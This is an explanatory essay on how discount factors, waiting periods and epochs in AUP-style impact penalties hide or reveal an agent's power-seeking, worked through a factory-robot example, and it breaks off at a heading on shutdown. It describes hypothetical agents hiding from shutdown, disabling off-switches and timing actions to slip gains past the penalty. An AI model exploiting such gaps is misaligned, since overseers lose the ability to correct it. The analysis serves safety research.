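# How the choice of time horizon hides or reveals power in attainable-utility and empowerment penalties

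## How a penalty on power measures what an agent could achieve

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own abilities, more than its task requires. AI safety researchers developed the idea mainly for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The penalties discussed here measure changes in what the agent could go on to achieve, rather than counting side effects such as broken vases or spilt paint. Any such measurement has to stop or fade out at some point in the future, and the choice of that point determines which kinds of power the agent is penalized for.

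### Why ability, and not a list of forbidden effects

Designers leave things out of reward functions. In an example from Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalize that. The designers can add the card, a vase and a phone charger on the floor to a list of forbidden effects and still miss something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, accept that explicit penalties may be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, but doubt that the approach scales, since it takes a lot of human input and richer environments require more.

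Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the reward function will be wrong at first. The designers watch the agent, notice a mistake, correct the reward and try again. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, it does little harm, because the designers can correct the reward. If it smashes an expensive machine on the way, the correction comes too late, and every later objective that needs the machine suffers. So the designers want the agent to stay able to do whatever they eventually ask of it, even though they don't yet know what that will be.

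Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), approximates this by having the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. The agent never pursues these goals, which are used only to measure its abilities. They can even be random. Five random functions were enough in the small grid worlds of the 2019 paper, and Turner told the podcast AXRP that follow-up work in larger environments needed only one. His intuition is that abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, a dead agent can do nothing, and a faster one can do most things sooner.

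The reason to penalize an agent for *gaining* ability is less obvious. Turner and his co-authors give the case of a robot whose designers are about to shut it down and correct it. A robot that is off can achieve nothing, so hiding in the factory increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. In a review of his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner later argued more generally that an agent without an "evil" goal has a reason to hurt people only if doing so makes it more able to reach its own goals. One commenter there objected that penalizing gains could cripple an agent. A button that stops the robot may be a supervisor's signal, which it should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove, and removing the button increases its ability equally in both cases. That objection still seems right. Turner told AXRP that he had become less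 hopeful about the method as a way to restrain very capable systems, partly because competing firms would each be tempted to allow their agents a little more impact.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the robot and the card. At each step the agent takes an *action*, such as walking or picking up the card, and the world moves to a new state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. If the task is to cross the room, the reward might be 1 on arrival and 0 before that. A *policy* is a rule that specifies the agent's action in every state.

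The agent tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards. This sum usually gives later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

The optimal value V(s) is the highest discounted reward that an agent could collect from state s onward under a given reward function. Turner calls this attainable utility. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares reward to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars that person could get within a year. The action value Q(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible afterwards.

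Suppose the credit card lies at the robot's feet, and a reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot holds the card. With γ = 0.9, a robot that already holds the card can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This robot needs one step to pick the card up, so V is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the Q-value of picking it up is also 9. If the robot does nothing for one step and then picks up the card, it gets 8.1. If it steps past the card and has to come back for it, it gets 7.29. If it kicks the card under the fridge, where its arm does not fit, it gets 0. These numbers describe what the robot could do, even if it has no interest in the card.

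### How far ahead a value reaches

A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), which is what an agent without discounting would collect in 1/(1−γ) steps. This number is therefore used as the *effective horizon*, a rule of thumb for how far ahead rewards still matter. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling an engine, uses this rule to interpret γ = 0.99 as taking about 100 future steps into account. By the same rule, γ = 0.9 gives 10 steps and γ = 0.996 gives 250.

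Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually and does not cut them off at the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the effective horizon of 100 steps keeps about 37% of its weight, and 37% of the value of a steady stream of reward lies beyond that point. With γ = 0.996, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 67%. With γ = 0.9, it keeps about 0.003%, which is negligible in practice.

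*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) restates an old result that, in expectation, discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting in a process that has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step. An agent with γ = 0.996 therefore values the future as if the world had a 1 in 250 chance of ending at each step.

The main alternative to discounting is a hard cut-off. The designers fix a number of steps T, add up the rewards until then without any discount, and ignore the rest. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists as one advantage that this avoids the systematic bias toward early rewards that discounting introduces. But a reward on the last step counts in full while a reward one step later is ignored, so the value of a situation depends on how much time is left, as *Optimization, Optimal Control,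 and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. For example, picking up the card with one step left is worth nothing, however long the robot could have held it afterwards.

Raising γ, which lengthens the agent's horizon, can change which action is best, and raising it further can change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs two small decision problems in which the agent must go left or right. In one, the best choice switches from left to right as γ passes 0.5. In the other, left is best when γ is very small or very large, and right is best in between.

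### The AUP penalty

AUP compares each action with doing nothing. The action of doing nothing is the no-op, written ∅. For an action a in state s, with the auxiliary reward functions numbered by i,

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The bars make gains and losses count alike. The agent then pursues, in place of its original reward R, the reduced reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

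The penalty is divided by a scale term because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. If a designer doubles every reward in an auxiliary function, its Q-values double but the best behavior stays the same, so a raw difference of 8 can't be interpreted by itself. When all auxiliary rewards are positive, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli divide by the total attainable utility after a no-op, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). They also mention dividing by the penalty of a mild reference action. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters, and they loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong R may be. Their defaults were λ = 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary functions.

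For the credit card, with "hold the card" as the only auxiliary function, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Action | Q at γ = 0.9 | Difference from ∅ | Divided by scale | The same at γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (∅) | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the card | 9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| Step past it | 7.29 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Kick it under the fridge | 0 | 8.1 | 1 | 1 |

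The last column shows the benefit of a long horizon. When γ is 0.9, the penalty for a harmless step is a tenth of the penalty for losing the card for good, because a one-step delay matters a great deal over a short horizon. When γ is 0.996, the harmless step receives almost no penalty, and the penalty for the loss is the same as before. Turner and colleagues found in their experiments that low values of γ produced a substantial penalty for merely moving.

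A scaled penalty of 1 means the agent has lost everything the auxiliary functions measure. In the grid worlds, this happens whenever the agent finishes its task, because the episode ends and the agent can attain nothing more. The reward for reaching the goal is then 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

Both terms depend on what "doing nothing" means. AUP uses a *stepwise inaction baseline*. At every step, the agent compares its action with a no-op from its current state, so it is not penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. This works well when an idle robot stays put until somebody corrects it. It works badly for a self-driving car in a bend, because a car that does nothing crashes. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats this example in its review of the field. Turner, on AXRP, also described worlds without any no-op, in which every move closes off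 some options.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends this form of penalty beyond grid worlds to language-model agents that edit code. It replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, which may be smaller models, and adjusts λ automatically as violations occur. The penalty has no discount factor, so how far ahead it reaches depends on what each overseer considers when scoring.

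### Three settings that involve time

The word "horizon" can refer to three different things in an agent of this kind, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The value horizon is how far into the future attainable utility is measured, as set by the discount factor γ or the cut-off T in the auxiliary Q-values. The penalty's horizon may differ from the one the agent uses for its own task. For example, Krakovna and colleagues give their reachability measure its own discount factor.

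The waiting period is how many steps of inaction the agent simulates after an action before it compares abilities. It matters because some actions cause damage only later. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, and by the time it falls off the end and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline for the next comparison. The remedy is to compare longer simulations, called inaction rollouts. In one, the agent puts the vase on the belt and then does nothing for a while, and in the other it does nothing from the start.

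The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent searches when it chooses what to do. It determines which future rewards and penalties enter the choice, but does not affect the size of the penalty for a given action.

Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments set all three horizons to different lengths. The auxiliary values used γ = 0.996, an effective horizon of 250 steps. The agents with a waiting period simulated inaction up to time step 9, and the planning agents planned nine steps ahead. No episode lasted longer than 20 steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about effects that take longer than the value horizon to develop.

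Other measures of ability also depend on a time horizon. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach, and with discounting, distant states count for less than near ones. Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions give it over where it ends up, and its definition requires a fixed number of steps (*The Geometry of Empowerment*, 2026). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER as an average of attainable utility over many reward functions, with the discount factor as one of its inputs.

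Very long horizons take more computation, and Naiff and Goel give another reason for caution about them. Almost any act has wildly diverging effects in the long run. For example, a person who lifts a finger may shift the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Under a measure that counted all of these effects, every action would have an enormous impact. Naiff and Goel conclude that a penalty should cover only predictable effects, which is sensible, though effects do not stop being predictable at any particular number of steps.

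A horizon that is too short leaves out any influence beyond it, and each of the three settings can cause this separately. A short value horizon gives little weight to abilities that take a long time to pay off. At γ = 0.99, an ability that pays off only after 1,000 steps carries about 0.004% of its full weight. A short waiting period misses consequences that appear only after the comparison. Even long simulations miss some effects, according to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper that Krakovna co-wrote. It therefore recommends a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start.

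The planning horizon causes trouble when it doesn't match the other two. An agent that plans nine steps ahead gives no weight to a penalty on the tenth, so it can walk into a position where every available action is heavily penalized. The opposite mismatch is more worrying. If an agent plans a thousand steps ahead but the attainable utilities in its penalty cover only ten, it can aim for a position of great power five hundred steps away and incur almost no penalty for the early preparations.

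## A worked example of power that matures after fifty steps

This example applies the AUP formulas to invented numbers to illustrate how small the penalty for such early preparations can be. A factory robot can get a machine that would let it do far more than it can now, but getting it takes fifty steps. In one version, the robot orders the machine, which then arrives without further effort. In the other, the robot builds the machine itself, one piece per step. The robot ends up with the same power either way, but at γ = 0.99 its total penalty for building is about 65 times its total penalty for ordering.

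### What one step of delay costs

The example needs only one auxiliary reward function, which gives the robot b = 0.1 for every step without the machine and 1 for every step with it. As in the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, this reward depends only on the robot's state and lies between 0 and 1. These values mean only that the robot could do ten times as well at some other goal with the machine as without it.

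Suppose the machine will be running after d more steps. The robot can then collect 0.1 on each of the next d steps and 1 on every step after that, so its attainable utility is

V(d) = b(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻¹) + γᵈ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = [b + (1 − b)γᵈ] / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the robot can attain 100 if the machine is already running, 64.5 if it is fifty steps away, and only 10 if it never arrives.

Now let the robot waste one step, so that the machine arrives after d + 1 steps instead of d. The two futures contain the same rewards except on a single step, d steps from now, when the robot gets b instead of 1. The loss is therefore

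V(d) − V(d+1) = (1 − b)γᵈ

This is also the raw penalty (before the scale term and λ are applied) for an action that brings the machine one step closer than a no-op would. It cannot exceed 0.9, however powerful the machine is over the long run, because it counts only one step of having the machine.

### Ordering the machine

The robot places the order, and fifty steps later the machine is running. With γ = 0.99, the Q-value of ordering is V(50) = 64.5. The Q-value of the no-op is V(51) = 63.9, because a robot that idles now can still order on the next step. The raw penalty is the difference, 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.54.

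AUP penalizes the robot only once for this machine. By the next step the order is on its way, and the machine will arrive whether or not the robot acts. The stepwise inaction baseline therefore includes the machine too, so the difference between acting and idling is zero. The robot's attainable utility rises from 64.5 to 100, and AUP penalizes only 0.54 of that 35.5 gain, or 1.5%.

A hard cut-off does worse. If the designers add up rewards over only the next 20 steps, the robot collects 20 × 0.1 = 2 whether it orders or idles, so the penalty is zero. Extending the cut-off to 1,000 steps raises the penalty to 0.9, still only 2% of a rise of 45.

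According to Turner and colleagues, the single-step comparison penalizes an action too little when the best policy for an auxiliary function would make the same gain on the next step. "Doing nothing" in the AUP formula means doing nothing once and then acting as well as possible, so the penalty measures only the advantage of acting one step earlier. For the same reason, the robot incurs little penalty for disabling an off-switch that it could still disable a step later.

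The penalty therefore depends on whether the opportunity lasts. If the supplier accepts orders only today, a robot that idles loses the machine for good, and its attainable utility falls to 10. The raw penalty for ordering is then 54.5, a hundred times larger, although the machine is the same. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier stops taking orders before the next step, the penalty is 5.9. AUP with a one-step comparison penalizes a robot heavily for taking a brief opportunity to gain power, but very little for taking a lasting one. It is hard to see why a designer would want that. Most sources of power that worry people, such as money, computing capacity or access to accounts, are available tomorrow as well as today.

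Many processes besides a delivery continue without the agent that started them. Somebody else may take several weeks to process an application for wider access, and a program may keep running on another computer after its author has stopped acting. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argues that creating a powerful successor is basically as impactful as being that successor. That may well hold when the comparison is made after the successor has done its work, but a one-step comparison can miss almost all of the impact.

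Under a plain inaction baseline, the ordered machine would never become part of the baseline, because each comparison is with the world in which the robot had never acted. But the robot would be penalized repeatedly for the same order. The raw penalties add up to about 830 by the time the machine arrives, and each later step adds another 35.5. Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to avoid this kind of repetition. Under the inaction baseline, a robot that rescues a vase is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole, which gives it a reason to break the vase after all, just as the robot here would have a reason to scrap the machine.

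### Building the machine step by step

Now suppose the robot has to build the machine itself. This takes fifty steps of work, and an idle step makes no progress. Each step of work again brings the machine one step closer than a no-op would, so the raw penalty with d steps to go is again 0.9γᵈ. This time the robot incurs it at every step.

| Step of the project | Steps to go (d) | Raw penalty at γ = 0.9 | Raw penalty at γ = 0.99 |
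|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 0.0046 | 0.54 |
| 11th | 40 | 0.013 | 0.60 |
| 26th | 25 | 0.065 | 0.70 |
| 41st | 10 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 50th | 1 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| All fifty | | 8.06 | 35.2 |
| Rise in attainable utility | | 8.95 | 35.5 |

The fifty penalties add up to γ times the robot's whole gain in attainable utility. Each one is γ[V(d−1) − V(d)], so the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving γ[V(0) − V(50)]. The factor of γ is a small correction that arises because a Q-value counts the effect of an action one step late.

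This is true even for a short-sighted measure. At γ = 0.9, with an effective horizon of ten steps, the first piece of work incurs almost no penalty. The penalties grow as the machine comes within reach, and about two thirds of the total falls on the last ten steps. A hard cut-off of 20 steps gives a similar result. The first 31 steps incur no penalty and the remaining 19 are penalized 0.9 each, for a total of 17.1, compared with a rise of 18. When a project needs work right up to the end, a short value horizon delays the penalty but hardly reduces it.

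The penalty can also be too large. Suppose the half-built machine falls apart whenever the robot stops for a step, so a no-op loses all progress. At γ = 0.9, the fifty raw penalties sum to 78.5, almost nine times what the robot gains. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner mentions an early prediction that AUP agents would not commit to plans in which a lapse would have a large impact, even if the completed plan would not. These numbers give that prediction some support.

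### Does splitting a plan into small steps hide it?

Critics of AUP in forum discussions objected that it penalizes actions one at a time, so an agent could reach any level of impact through a long enough series of actions, each with a penalty smaller than its reward. The objection seems strong because fifty tiny penalties look easy to ignore.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner addresses part of this problem by considering what happens when designers grade a plan at finer intervals. By the triangle inequality, finer steps can raise the total penalty but never lower it. If attainable utility goes from 64 to 100 in one action, the raw penalty is 36. If it goes from 64 to 120 and then back down to 100, the penalties are 56 and 20, or 76 in total. Scaling doesn't undo this, because in the 2018 version the designers measure each penalty against the impact of one small reference action,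 such as making a paperclip, and that action stays the same size.

Dividing the steps more finely doesn't raise the total penalty for the home-built machine. Every step moves attainable utility in the same direction, so cutting each step in half would give twice as many penalties of about half the size. The total would rise only if some steps partly undid others. Coarse actions are the real danger. If "build the machine, use it and take it apart" counts as one action, the gain and the loss cancel before the penalty is calculated, and it may be close to zero. Some people suggested making the penalty independent of how finely one divides the actions. Turner replied that grading whole plans could come closer to this, but that the agent would then not be dynamically consistent, meaning it could not expect to judge its later choices as it judges them now.

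So the reply works, but only if each comparison begins where the last one ended, because otherwise the penalties don't add up to the full change. The 2018 formula meets this condition. At each step, it compares following the plan through that step and then waiting for the remaining steps with following it only through the previous step and then waiting. The comparisons therefore form an unbroken chain from doing nothing to carrying out the whole plan. Under that formula, ordering a machine incurs a large penalty, as long as the machine arrives before the plan ends.

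The one-step comparison misses changes that unfold without further action by the robot. Once the robot has ordered the machine, the next comparison starts from a world in which the machine is already coming. The penalty therefore never counts the difference between that world and the one without the order, which accounts for 35 of the 35.5. The critics were right that a long plan can incur little penalty, but this depends on how much of the work the world does while the agent is idle, not on the number of steps.

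Even where the penalties add up, a designer can lose them by ignoring small ones. At γ = 0.99, stepping past the credit card from the earlier example incurs a scaled penalty of 0.01, so a designer who wants the robot to move about freely might disregard any penalty up to that size. That threshold would remove all fifty scaled penalties for building the machine, which lie between 0.0085 and 0.0091 and total 0.44.

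Discounting the penalties has a similar effect. Suppose the robot at γ = 0.9 plans its project in advance and weights each future penalty by the same discount factor. The penalties grow at exactly the rate the discount shrinks them, so each of the fifty counts as 0.0046 at the start, and their sum is 0.23 instead of 8.06. Discounting shrinks the machine's benefits too, so it doesn't make the project more attractive to a robot that wants only the machine. It matters mainly for a robot whose own reward arrives before the last steps, when the penalties are largest.

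An agent can also stop counting the penalties for its past actions. Turner noticed this in his own formula, which used penalties only to grade future plans. In his example, an agent expects pressing a button to bring some reward and some penalty, and it would never plan to press the button more than five times. But if the reward keeps failing to appear, the agent makes a new plan each time and may keep pressing indefinitely. Turner's fix was to count earlier penalties in any plan that involves acting again. A robot that builds its machine in installments would need the same rule if its designers meant to limit its total impact.

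### Why a longer value horizon is not enough

The ordered machine is the harder case. It arrives after fifty steps, and a measure with γ = 0.9 gives a reward that far away a weight of only 0.005. Raising γ gives distant rewards more weight and so increases the raw penalty for ordering, but it does not increase the scaled penalty, which is the one the robot receives.

| γ | Effective horizon | Attainable utility before the order | With the machine running | Raw penalty | Scaled penalty |
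|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.05 | 10 | 0.0046 | 0.0045 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 5.42 | 25 | 0.12 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 64.5 | 100 | 0.54 | 0.0085 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 209 | 250 | 0.74 | 0.0035 |

The scaled penalty peaks at about 0.022 near γ = 0.96 and then falls. At γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, it is lower than at γ = 0.9. It falls because the raw penalty stays below 0.9 while the scale term, the attainable utility after a no-op, keeps growing with the horizon. Dividing by the loss from one step of inaction would remove this shrinkage.

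At γ = 0.9, the penalty for starting toward a tenfold gain in ability is less than a twentieth of the penalty for stepping past a credit card. At γ = 0.996, the two penalties are about the same. Changing λ doesn't change the ratio between them, because λ multiplies both.

The third and fourth columns show that a robot without the machine has 10% of the attainable utility of a robot with it at γ = 0.9, but 84% at γ = 0.996, even before it has ordered anything. The far-sighted measure already includes all the power the robot could still take, because a robot that can order a machine whenever it likes could collect nearly as much as one that already has it. Actually taking that power therefore adds little to the measure.

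Participants in forum discussions of AUP extended this idea to an agent that plans perfectly in a world without chance. Its attainable utility for its own goal already reflects every step of its best plan, including any takeover, so carrying out the plan changes nothing except that time passes and rewards come in. Adding chance makes little difference, because good and bad surprises cancel on average if the agent's expectations are right. In this sense the agent always had the power, and an observer who says it "gained" power has only just found out. Some participants became pessimistic that anyone would find a clean formula for "don't gain power", since it isn't clear what the gain should be compared with.

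That conclusion seems too strong. The difference between a robot that could order a machine and one that already has it matters to the people in charge. Before the order, a supervisor can still lock the account or talk to the supplier. Afterwards, the supervisor has to deal with a stronger robot. The optimal value V leaves this difference out if it is computed from a model in which nobody interferes. Including interference would help, as the example of the unreliable supplier suggests, because the penalty for taking an opportunity is higher when that opportunity might disappear. But the penalty would then depend on how well the designers had modeled their own future vigilance, and I expect few would get that right.

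### Waiting before comparing

A better fix is to keep the value horizon unchanged and lengthen the waiting period, as Turner and colleagues propose for delayed effects. Here the robot compares ordering and then idling with idling the whole time, and the waiting period starts when it makes the choice.

At γ = 0.99, a comparison ten steps after the choice sets V(40), where the machine is forty steps away, against V(50), where the robot has yet to order. The raw penalty is 5.8, over ten times the one-step figure. After 25 steps it is 15.6. After fifty steps the machine is running in one future and still not ordered in the other, and the penalty is 35.5, the entire rise. Waiting longer does not increase it. The robot is still penalized only once, since on later steps both futures contain the machine. The penalty for the home-built machine stays about the same for any waiting period, because that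 project makes no progress while the robot idles.

The waiting period also changes which value horizon works best. These are the penalties for ordering, scaled by the attainable utility of the idle future.

| γ | One-step comparison | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.083 | 8.6 |
| 0.96 | 0.022 | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.0085 | 0.089 | 0.55 |
| 0.996 | 0.0035 | 0.036 | 0.20 |

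In the last column, the most short-sighted measure gives the largest penalty because the simulation has already run long enough for the machine to arrive. Looking further ahead only adds credit, in the idle future, for the machine that the robot could still order, which lowers the penalty. With a hard cut-off, the measure registers the machine only if the waiting period and the cut-off add up to more than the fifty steps the machine takes to arrive. A cut-off of 20 steps misses the machine completely with a waiting period of 30 steps and begins to register it at 31.

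The published grid-world agents would have done rather poorly here. With their γ of 0.996 and a nine-step wait, ordering the machine incurs a scaled penalty of 0.032, about a sixth of the penalty for a fifty-step wait.

A penalty based on a less complete model can also work better, provided it compares outcomes after a long enough wait. Suppose the auxiliary values come from an evaluator that models what running machines can do but not the robot's ability to order one. The one-step comparison finds no difference when the robot orders the machine, and none when the machine arrives, because by then the machine is in the baseline too. After a fifty-step wait, the comparison is between 100 and 10, so the penalty is 90. Because the evaluator leaves out ordering, it doesn't credit the idle robot with power it has not taken. But an evaluator that doesn't model how power is acquired will also miss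 sources of power that a capable agent can see.

A penalty that counts the whole gain in power may still not deter the robot. At γ = 0.99 with a fifty-step wait, the scaled penalty is 0.55, which the default λ of 0.67 reduces to a single deduction of 0.37. If the machine also raised the robot's reward on its own task by 0.9 per step, the robot would recover the deduction on the first step of using it. To deter the robot, a designer would have to raise λ considerably, which would also increase the penalties for harmless actions.

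The designers must choose how long to wait without knowing what the agent will find to do. A machine that takes 500 steps to arrive would raise the robot's attainable utility by 89 at γ = 0.99, but with a waiting period of fifty steps, the raw penalty for ordering it is 0.39.

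## The 2018 proposal: a fixed period and a fixed horizon

The first version of AUP sets the penalty's horizon at the end of the agent's own planning period. Turner posted it on the forum LessWrong in 2018, under the name TurnTrout, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent that plans nothing beyond a certain date has no reason to gather power for use after it, so a penalty that reaches at least that far ought to register any power the agent wants. This is the most developed argument for a particular value horizon, but it is only about half right.

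### Two lengths of time

The 2018 version has no discount factor. Attainable utility is the highest expected score the agent could reach over the next m steps, taking into account how the world might respond to each action. Each auxiliary function gives a whole sequence of experience a score between 0 and 1, and an agent that has been shut down scores 0 on all of them. In theory the penalty covers every computable utility function, with more weight on those that a shorter program can express.

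The second length is the *epoch*, a period of m′ steps within which the agent plans. Turner's example is 100 years. At each step the agent works out the best plan for the rest of the epoch and takes its first action. Nothing after the epoch counts toward the agent's own goal. When the epoch ends, a new one begins.

In the factory robot example, suppose m and the epoch are both 100 steps. The auxiliary function is the average reward over the next 100 steps, where a step still earns 0.1 without the machine and 1 with it. If the machine will be running in d steps, with d at most 100, the robot's attainable utility is 1 − 0.009d. This is 1 when the machine is already running, 0.55 when it is 50 steps away, and 0.1 when it cannot be running within 100 steps.

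### The larger of two penalties

For every action in a plan, the 2018 formula can compare the agent's abilities at two different moments.

The long-term penalty compares attainable utility at the end of the plan with what it would have been if the robot had stayed idle. Suppose the robot orders the machine on the first step of the epoch. A hundred steps later the machine has long been running, and attainable utility is 1. If the robot had stayed idle, it could still order the machine at that point, so attainable utility would be 0.55. The long-term penalty is the difference, 0.45.

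The immediate penalty makes its comparison right after the action. Here it is 0.009, the value lost by getting the machine one step later, as the last section explained.

A penalty measured only at the end of the epoch misses power that the robot gains and loses before then. Suppose the robot can rent a machine for twenty steps, and the offer is good only today. Immediately after accepting, it can attain a utility of 0.28, compared with 0.1 if it declines, so the immediate penalty is 0.18. By the end of the epoch the machine is back with its owner, and the long-term penalty is zero. Turner gives temporary self-improvement as an example of this kind of impact. He therefore suggests using the larger of the two penalties, so that the long-term penalty covers slow effects and the immediate penalty covers temporary ones.

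The 2018 proposal turns these numbers into a limit by taking the impact of making one paperclip, the reference action, as the unit and allowing the agent a budget of N units. If making a paperclip changes attainable utility by 0.01 and N is 10, the budget is 0.1. The agent's own utility for the whole epoch lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the agent never takes an action whose penalty exceeds the budget. The penalty for ordering the machine is four and a half times the budget. This is an advantage over the 2019 version, in which the robot could make up for a one-time deduction on its first step with the machine. Here it cannot, however useful the machine is, because no plan can score more than 1.

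### Does the penalty need to reach further than the plan?

The argument for tying m to m′ concerns self-improvement. The agent ignores everything after the current epoch, so it improves itself only if doing so helps in at least one step of that epoch. Turner reasons that if m is at least as long as the epoch, the immediate penalty covers that step too, for all the auxiliary functions at once. He conjectures that AUP therefore penalizes general self-improvement heavily as soon as the agent understands its benefits, and that this would prevent a runaway increase in ability.

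The rented machine example shows a gap in the argument. Suppose the robot can still rent the machine only once, for twenty steps, but the offer stays open until the epoch ends. Renting now and renting one step later then give the same average over the next hundred steps, so the immediate penalty is zero. The long-term penalty is also zero, because by the end of the epoch the offer has expired and any rented machine has been returned, so the robot can attain 0.1 whether or not it rented. Yet the robot has ten times its usual ability for a fifth of the epoch. The full penalty covers all computable functions, some of which depend on the exact date, so it would not be zero, but it need not be large. A penalty whose horizon covers the whole epoch can therefore be almost zero if it compares the robot with an agent that could do the same thing one step later.

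The argument is much stronger for lasting power, but this is due to the long-term penalty rather than the immediate one. The table gives the long-term penalty for ordering a machine at different points in the epoch.

| Steps of the epoch already gone | Machine takes 50 steps to arrive | Machine takes 150 steps to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.225 | 0 |
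| 90 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the middle column, every order that can still arrive within the epoch gets the full penalty of 0.45. The penalty shrinks only for orders placed too late to help the robot before the epoch ends. The right-hand column shows that the measure also counts effects beyond the agent's plans. A machine that takes 150 steps to arrive never helps the robot in this epoch, but an early order still gets a large penalty because the long-term comparison starts at step 100 and covers the next 100 steps.

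So an agent that deliberately gathers lasting power to use within the epoch will incur the penalty. But the penalty can miss influence that the agent does not want for its own sake. Suppose a supplier gives a useful part today to any customer who signs a contract, and the contract also brings the 150-step machine. The robot wants the part. If it signs on the first step, the penalty is 0.45 and it must do without the part. If it idles for fifty steps and then signs, the long-term penalty is zero, and it still has half the epoch to use the part. The machine, which the robot never sought, arrives in the next epoch, when the robot's past penalties have been reset and the machine is part of the baseline.

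Damage can escape the penalty in the same way as power. A leak that starts 250 steps from now falls outside both comparisons, no matter when the robot causes it. An agent that is indifferent to the distant future will not seek to harm it, but it will not try to avoid harming it either, and impact penalties are meant to prevent unintended harm.

### What goes wrong near the end

Turner saw most of this and listed it among the open problems. The formula captures less long-term impact as the epoch runs out, and he asks to what extent agents would therefore wait until late in the epoch to act. Something similar happened in one of his grid worlds, where the agent had to cross a corridor without running over a dog. The formula measures impact as if the agent stopped after each action, so stepping into the dog's path looked harmful as long as there was time left for a collision. The agent waited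 until near the end of its plan to cross. The delay did no harm, and it was a reaction to an overly strict penalty, whereas the robot with its contract exploits a lenient one. But it shows that an agent under this formula times its actions by the end of its plan.

He also notes that an agent could arrange for a consequence to arrive after the epoch, or even after the m steps that follow it. To prevent this, he adds a test that penalizes any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. An action that serves only to postpone a consequence would fail this test. The test would not stop the robot with the contract, because signing helps its goal and the waiting beforehand consists of no-ops, which never incur a penalty.

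The fixed horizon m causes a separate problem. An agent could use up all its resources except those it needs for the next m steps, and its attainable utility over m steps would hardly change. Turner thinks the paperclip unit may solve this but doesn't explain how. That unit has its own short horizon, since the designers calculate it from the immediate penalty to isolate the resources that making a paperclip uses. He expects this to scale the penalty for using resources properly but warns that it might not cover actions with delayed effects. His concern seems justified, because the long-term penalty for ordering the machine is fifty times the immediate one, and dividing both by the same short-horizon unit doesn't determine how much a delayed effect should count.

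Neither of the obvious repairs works. Making the epoch endless would probably freeze the agent. At a sufficiently remote date, one paperclip more or less makes no difference to what the agent could achieve, so the long-term version of the unit would probably shrink to zero. As a safeguard, the formula forbids every action except the no-op when that happens.

The other repair is a sliding window, in which the agent always plans the next m′ steps, so the end never gets closer. Turner objects that such an agent seems to be dynamically inconsistent. Suppose a harvest is due at step 120 and the window is 100 steps long. At step 0 the harvest doesn't count, so the robot has no reason to save the seed and may burn it for warmth. At step 20 the harvest does count, and the robot would rather have kept the seed. An agent that can foresee such reversals has a reason to restrict its own future choices,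 which designers don't want in a system they hope to correct. With a fixed end date, the agent always evaluates plans up to the same final step, and Turner proves that its evaluations then agree over time as long as the paperclip unit stays constant. The consistency of the 2018 version therefore depends on the same deadline that weakens its penalty. With an epoch of 100 years this may not matter for decades, but nobody can compute the best plan for a century, and a shorter epoch brings the deadline closer.

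### The promise to shut the agent down

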